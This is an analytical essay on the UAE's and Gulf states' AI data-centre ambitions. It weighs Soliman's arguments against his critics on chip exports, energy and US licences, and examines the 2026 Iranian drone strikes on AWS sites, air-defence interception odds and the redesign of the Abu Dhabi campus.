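A lack of chips can hold AI back, as can a lack of energy, and the UAE has waited a long time for chips. Georgia Adamson, a technology researcher quoted in *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (Bhakta, 2026), said that none of the chips promised in the 2025 deal had arrived by May 2026. American policy caused that delay, but chips are also in short supply.

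In the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), data centres double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Asianet Newsable's summary of the IEA's November 2026 outlook lists slow grid connections and scarce power equipment among the limits on growth, along with shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished product. The Gulf can help with slow grid connections, but it can do little about the other limits and has to compete for the same equipment.

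This also helps explain how Soliman can call compute both scarce and easy to replicate. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that compute depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres, whereas oil had a single geographic one. Chips are the scarce part, while power and buildings are easier to replicate. The United States controls who gets the best chips, so it has most of the leverage.

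### The case for building elsewhere

Soliman's most direct critics, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made their case in Foreign Policy just before Trump's trip. They argue that America's energy shortage is largely a regulatory problem, and that companies would find ways to build at home if federal and state governments issued permits faster. If that failed, they say, companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway, which have plenty of energy and are much more reliable allies.

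Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that selling chips to the Gulf would also hurt the United States. Every major AI company wants more chips than it can get, so each chip sold to a Gulf company is one fewer for an American company. Selling only to American companies that build in the Gulf wouldn't solve the problem. Once one of them used cheap Gulf energy and capital, its rivals would feel pressure to follow, and the United States could end up depending on the region for AI as it once did for oil. Since China could not offer the Gulf a better deal, they saw no reason for the United States to hurry.

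They would let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf with partners such as G42, but keep the largest and most advanced ones out. Emirati companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In exchange, the Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and chip industries.

In a later article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the risk from exporting tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be manageable. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Emirati or Saudi companies on course to build data centres fit for the most advanced models. They count each of Nvidia's GB200 chips as 2.5 H100s. At that rate, G42's November licence comes to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, well below their limit. But if G42 received a fifth of 500,000 such chips a year, it would get about 250,000 H100-equivalents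 annually and pass the limit in under two years.

The critics make a strong case about chips but are too optimistic about energy. The IEA's outlook finds that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia and Finland, which is one of the critics' alternatives, far exceed what local grids can now support. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Moving those chips to Abu Dhabi would deprive American AI developers of very little computing power, provided an American company still owned and used them. The critics' objection is much stronger against chips sold to G42.

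### Soliman's reply

Soliman (2025) answered in Foreign Policy that July with *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*. He argued that rejecting the UAE and Saudi Arabia out of suspicion, or because they are not democracies, would leave a vacuum for China to fill. That was a weak reason to approve so many advanced chips so soon, because China could not yet supply them on this scale.

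Soliman made a better case in December. *From Crude to Compute* cites his critics' article and accepts that the United States should build as much as it can at home and among close allies. He argues that this still won't meet demand, so it should build in the Gulf at the same time. America's alliances with countries like Canada and Norway are strong enough to survive some data centres going elsewhere, while its influence in the Gulf is less secure. This is persuasive as long as there are enough chips for the United States, its close allies and the Gulf.

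Soliman concedes that they may not be. Unless the world makes more chips, he writes, allocation "inevitably risks becoming zero-sum", and a chip in the Gulf could mean one less for Europe or another allied market. He doesn't mention American companies, whose losses were his critics' main concern. Senate Democrats had also said the deals would deprive American developers of chips they needed, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*.

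Soliman's solution to the shortage is for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to expand, possibly with a factory in the Gulf. But an advanced chip factory takes years to build and staff, so it would not help in the next few years, when he says Washington has its best chance to tie the Gulf to American technology.

### Empty data centres and American licences

Soliman also warns the Gulf states that they could build data centres nobody uses. He compares the danger to China's "ghost cities", where developers built whole districts long before people moved in. Without customers, engineers and useful applications, data centres become stranded assets.

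Soliman says much less about who the customers would be. His target markets contain more than 1.5 billion people, but he doesn't estimate what they would pay for AI. Even spread over ten years, the campus would cost $15 billion to $25 billion a year, not counting electricity, staff or replacement chips. American companies could fill it with computing work from other regions, so the project depends more on their commitment than on demand in Africa or South Asia.

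Talent is a smaller obstacle if the UAE mainly wants to rent out compute, because running a data centre takes far fewer AI researchers than building a leading model. But Soliman wants the UAE to do both, and he cites as an example the Chinese company DeepSeek, where more than half of the AI researchers trained only in China. The UAE would struggle to copy that with its small pool of talent.

Dependence on American licences is harder to escape. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to withhold future licences Washington's strongest tool, because the UAE must replace its chips every few years. This is a good safeguard for the United States, but it allows a foreign government to let the UAE's most expensive infrastructure go out of date. Soliman praises the Gulf's pursuit of "genuine agency" in AI but doesn't explain how a country keeps that agency while it depends on American licences.

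In *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground*, Plagmeijer (2026) quotes Obaid AlZaabi, a political and AI analyst, who says that Washington made the UAE choose between the United States and China, and that the UAE is now "buying into the order" by taking a stake in American AI. Investors get some influence, and American AI companies need the money. But the UAE's matching data centres would be on American soil and under American law, so they would also give Washington more leverage over Abu Dhabi.

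In July 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced chip exports to the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). A later administration could reverse that decision, just as the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule. The treaty-like compact that Soliman proposes would give the UAE more protection only if it limited Washington's freedom to refuse licences, the power his critics most want it to keep.

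## What the Iranian strikes of 2026 did to the argument

Soliman published his primer on 26 February 2026, two days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In it, he wrote that the Gulf states were "not betting on a handful of vulnerable facilities", because the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar would spread their planned 8 to 10 gigawatts over many sites, grids and operators. He accepted that an enemy could destroy a data centre, but argued that its work could move elsewhere, so the loss would be nothing like a sudden cut in oil supply. He therefore thought the United States would not have to defend Gulf compute as it had once defended oil.

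The UAE's plan fit this description poorly because at least half of the capacity Soliman was counting would sit on a single campus in Abu Dhabi.

### The attack on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Middle East Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the sites went offline, disrupting banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Russia and Ukraine had already targeted data centres, but Soliman says this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's services.

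Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted for supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS and runs Anthropic's Claude model on it for some intelligence functions, though it is unclear whether the strikes affected any of this.

In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE "availability zones" (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, so that a fault in one zone should not stop the others. In Bahrain, Iran had damaged several zones, and the whole AWS region there was effectively offline. Zones protect well against a fire or a power cut, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that they give limited protection when an attack destroys several sites in one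 region.

Soliman was partly right about recovery. Customers with copies elsewhere could move their work, and Amazon told them to, but those without copies lost data for good. Recovery also took place outside the damaged sites, often outside the Gulf. If a bank moves its work from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in India, the bank recovers and Amazon keeps a customer, but the UAE loses the business.

### Soliman's reply

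In May 2026 Soliman answered commentators who thought the strikes had ended the Gulf's AI ambitions. He believed Iran had wanted company boards to ask whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in. He thought Iran had failed, because the region still had its capital, energy and location. He put most weight on capital. Sovereign wealth funds invest for generations, he argued, and their money "does not get spooked because a drone or a missile got through".

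He also claimed that threats tend to concentrate investment, and gave three examples:

- Ukraine expanded its defence-technology industry under Russian bombardment, and Western arms companies expanded there because of the war.
- South Korea began a state-led industrial push after President Richard Nixon signalled a partial withdrawal of American troops in 1969.
- Taiwan built its semiconductor industry during five decades of threats from China.

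These examples show that a government under threat may invest more in an industry it considers vital. They are weaker evidence of how foreign customers will respond. The war in Ukraine created demand for Ukrainian drones, but Iranian attacks give nobody a new reason to rent computing power in Abu Dhabi. South Korea feared losing its protector, but nobody was bombing its new factories. China has not bombed Taiwan's chip plants either, and their customers have few alternatives. Soliman calls compute "replicable", which means the Gulf's customers have more alternatives. He also chose three successes, but a fair test would also include industries that left after a threat.

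Soliman acknowledged that the Gulf had never faced such a long and direct attack, and that strikes on its power plants could take away its cheap electricity. He also admitted that American cloud companies tolerate less risk than Gulf governments because they answer to shareholders. To address this, he pointed out that Gulf states often put up the capital for a project. That protects an American company from losing the cost of the building, but it could still lose its customers' data or their trust.

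### The Ukrainian playbook

Some people in Washington wanted to move AI work out of the Gulf altogether. According to Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, they believed that the region was too unstable for critical infrastructure and that there was "no playbook" for building AI infrastructure in contested territory. He called the second belief untrue. Foreign Policy, which published the article in July, summarised his advice as copying Kyiv's response to Russian threats to Ukraine's digital infrastructure.

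Ukraine did keep its digital services running under fire, but partly by sending data abroad. Just before the Russian invasion of 2022, its parliament changed the law to let government data leave the country, and ministries then copied much of it to foreign cloud servers. Moving data abroad is a good way to keep a state working when its data centres are in danger, but it is much less useful to a country that wants foreigners to bring their computing in. Ukraine has not built anything like a gigawatt AI campus during the war.

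The UAE could still use the method for its own records, but it would give up some independence. In May, Responsible Statecraft, a website that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, described a "sovereignty trap" in which Gulf states had tied their most sensitive data to the facilities under attack. A copy in Europe or India would be safer from Iranian drones, but a foreign government would have legal power over it.

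### Who would defend the data centres

In May, Soliman proposed that Gulf states avoid putting gigawatts of capacity in one place, install spare power and cooling, and design physical and cyber defences from the start. He also called for defence arrangements, either with the United States or among the Gulf states, that would give compute "the same priority as energy facilities".

This is hard to reconcile with what he had written three months earlier. Both positions could be right if the Gulf states did all the defending themselves, a possibility he leaves open.

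It seems unlikely for the Abu Dhabi campus. American companies would receive four-fifths of the chips under the preliminary terms. The campus's first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). An attack on the campus would put Washington under heavy pressure to respond.

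Goldman reports in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that after Iran bombarded several of its neighbours' data centres, American forces hit back by attacking one of Iran's. This weakens Soliman's February claim that compute creates "shared interests, not binding security liabilities". It doesn't prove that the United States would go to war over a data centre, because the two countries were already at war.

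Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* quotes the analyst Mona Yacoubian, who thought the United States would struggle to win the AI race without "deepening exposure in a volatile region it officially seeks to deprioritize".

Soliman described two options for air defence. Gulf states could put dedicated defences around each cluster of data centres, or rely on the national systems that protect cities and bases. He thought the national approach might cost more and carry more risk, because a whole country is harder to defend than a single point. He gave no cost estimate for either option.

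### What the interception figures show

Soliman argued that defending data centres was "eminently feasible" because the Gulf's air defences had done well. On the figures he cites, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. The defences had stopped about 93 per cent of the missiles and 95 per cent of the drones.

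Those rates are less reassuring for a single large target. Suppose each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, whatever happens to the others. The chance that defenders stop all of 20 drones is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, which leaves about a 64 per cent chance of at least one hit. Even defences that stopped 99 per cent of drones would leave a substantial risk from a large attack.

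| Drones aimed at one site | Chance of at least one hit if defences stop 95% | Chance if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

To keep the chance of a hit from 20 drones below 5 per cent, defenders would need an interception rate of about 99.7 per cent. Missiles got through slightly more often than drones, so ten missiles would have about an even chance of scoring at least one hit.

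The real odds could be better or worse. Iran launched its missiles and drones at many targets over more than two months, but it could send a large group at one campus in a single night. Defenders might then run short of interceptors, and the last drones to arrive would be more likely to get through. A campus with its own defences, though, could do better than the national average. Some of the missiles and drones that failed may also have broken down on the way. The number of drones Iran aimed at the three Amazon sites would be a more useful guide, but Soliman doesn't give it.

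One drone would not destroy a 5-gigawatt campus. The damage would depend on whether it struck one hall of servers or the power and cooling equipment that several halls share. Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, will cost $30 billion, or about $6 billion for each 200 megawatts, so Iran could do a lot of financial damage with a few cheap drones.

### Breaking up the campus

Emirati officials appear to agree with Soliman that 5 gigawatts is too much to put in one place. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, and four of them said it would probably build a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. They were also adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming to the design.

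G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

If the UAE goes ahead, the project will look more like the dispersed system Soliman described in February. Dispersal limits the damage from an attack but doesn't make a hit less likely. Twenty drones aimed at one of five equal sites would still have a 64 per cent chance of hitting it, but the UAE would risk a fifth of its capacity instead of all of it. But it would need air defences, power connections and backup cooling at all five sites, so Soliman's advice to spread out makes his option of defending each cluster more expensive.

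The first phase will stay near the air base, with some added protection. Iran's armed forces threatened it in an April video, which showed a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

Insurers doubt that hardening will help much. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told Goldman that data centres are basically giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to protect them from bombs and drones. A mountain would protect the servers better than a warehouse, but they would still depend on power lines and cooling equipment that extend outside it.

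### Insurance, customers and cables

Insurance has become more expensive, and some insurers don't want the risk. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that technology companies can't pass all of the risk to insurers even when they find cover. A Gulf government could absorb the rest, which would fit Soliman's point about patient capital, but doing so would reduce the region's cost advantage.

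A company's directors also have to justify the decision to build. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks by what "fiduciary logic" a board could approve a ten-year commitment in a region under missile and drone threat. But it also notes that the investment firm Brookfield is going ahead with its $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar, which supports Soliman's case by showing that at least one large foreign investor still considers such a commitment justified.

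Some customers have looked elsewhere. India received enquiries for up to 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity within a couple of weeks, according to AGSI, and AWS and Microsoft were exploring ways to redirect work there and to Singapore. The enquiries may not lead to contracts, but they show that India can compete for the South Asian customers Soliman wants the Gulf to serve.

Moving work abroad also depends on undersea cables. Many of the Gulf's cables run through the Strait of Hormuz or the Bab al-Mandab strait near Yemen, and the war has made repairs harder. In May, media linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards demanded that foreign cable operators get Iranian permits, pay tolls and give repair work to Iranian companies, according to the Hoover Institution. In Responsible Statecraft's *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (2026), Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global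 Affairs warns that an attack on cables and data centres together would do more harm than the two attacks separately. He expects it would cause weeks or months of poor service, but not a complete blackout. This is a serious problem for Soliman's February argument, which relied on moving work elsewhere.

The UAE's choice of American technology may have raised the risk of an Iranian attack. Responsible Statecraft noted in May that Iran had struck AWS but had not targeted Chinese data centres in the Gulf. The UAE also hosts American troops, so Iran would have had reasons to attack it even if it had used Chinese servers. Still, according to Foreign Policy, G42 was the only non-American company on Iran's list of technology targets. Because the United States has no duty to defend the Gulf, Soliman's "compute-for-alignment" bargain looks like a worse deal for the UAE than it did in February.

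Some outside researchers share Soliman's confidence that the Gulf will keep building. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, says in its *Iran and the Middle East* that the incentives to build data centres there "remain for now". AGSI expects some large projects to stall but sees no general retreat from AI.

### Where the projects stood in late 2026

The war has eased more than once without ending. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April, and by mid-June a US-Iran agreement seemed to be easing tensions, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria's post-war tech risks* (2026). On 21 July Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again. At the end of November, Responsible Statecraft still described the conflict as unresolved.

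Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that state-backed companies had kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus during the war, after taking steps to protect their workers. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected to start operating before the end of the year. That would be an achievement in wartime, but it is only 4 per cent of the planned 5 gigawatts.

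Washington lifted its chip restrictions in July, but Iran and later the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which delayed deliveries of hardware, according to DW. These delays limit the benefit of easier access to licences.

American companies have been more hesitant than the Emirati government. In *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, Combs (2026) quotes a remark at a June forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away". None of the American partners in Stargate UAE has publicly pulled out. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress", while Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco did not respond to questions about the revised plans. Amazon had given no date for finishing its repairs.

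OpenAI's position is the most worrying for Soliman's case. It was supposed to be the campus's first tenant and eventually take a fifth of its capacity. In September it had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The delay may have causes other than the war, and OpenAI could still sign. So far, events support both Soliman's prediction that the UAE would keep building and his critics' warning that foreign companies would be slower to commit.
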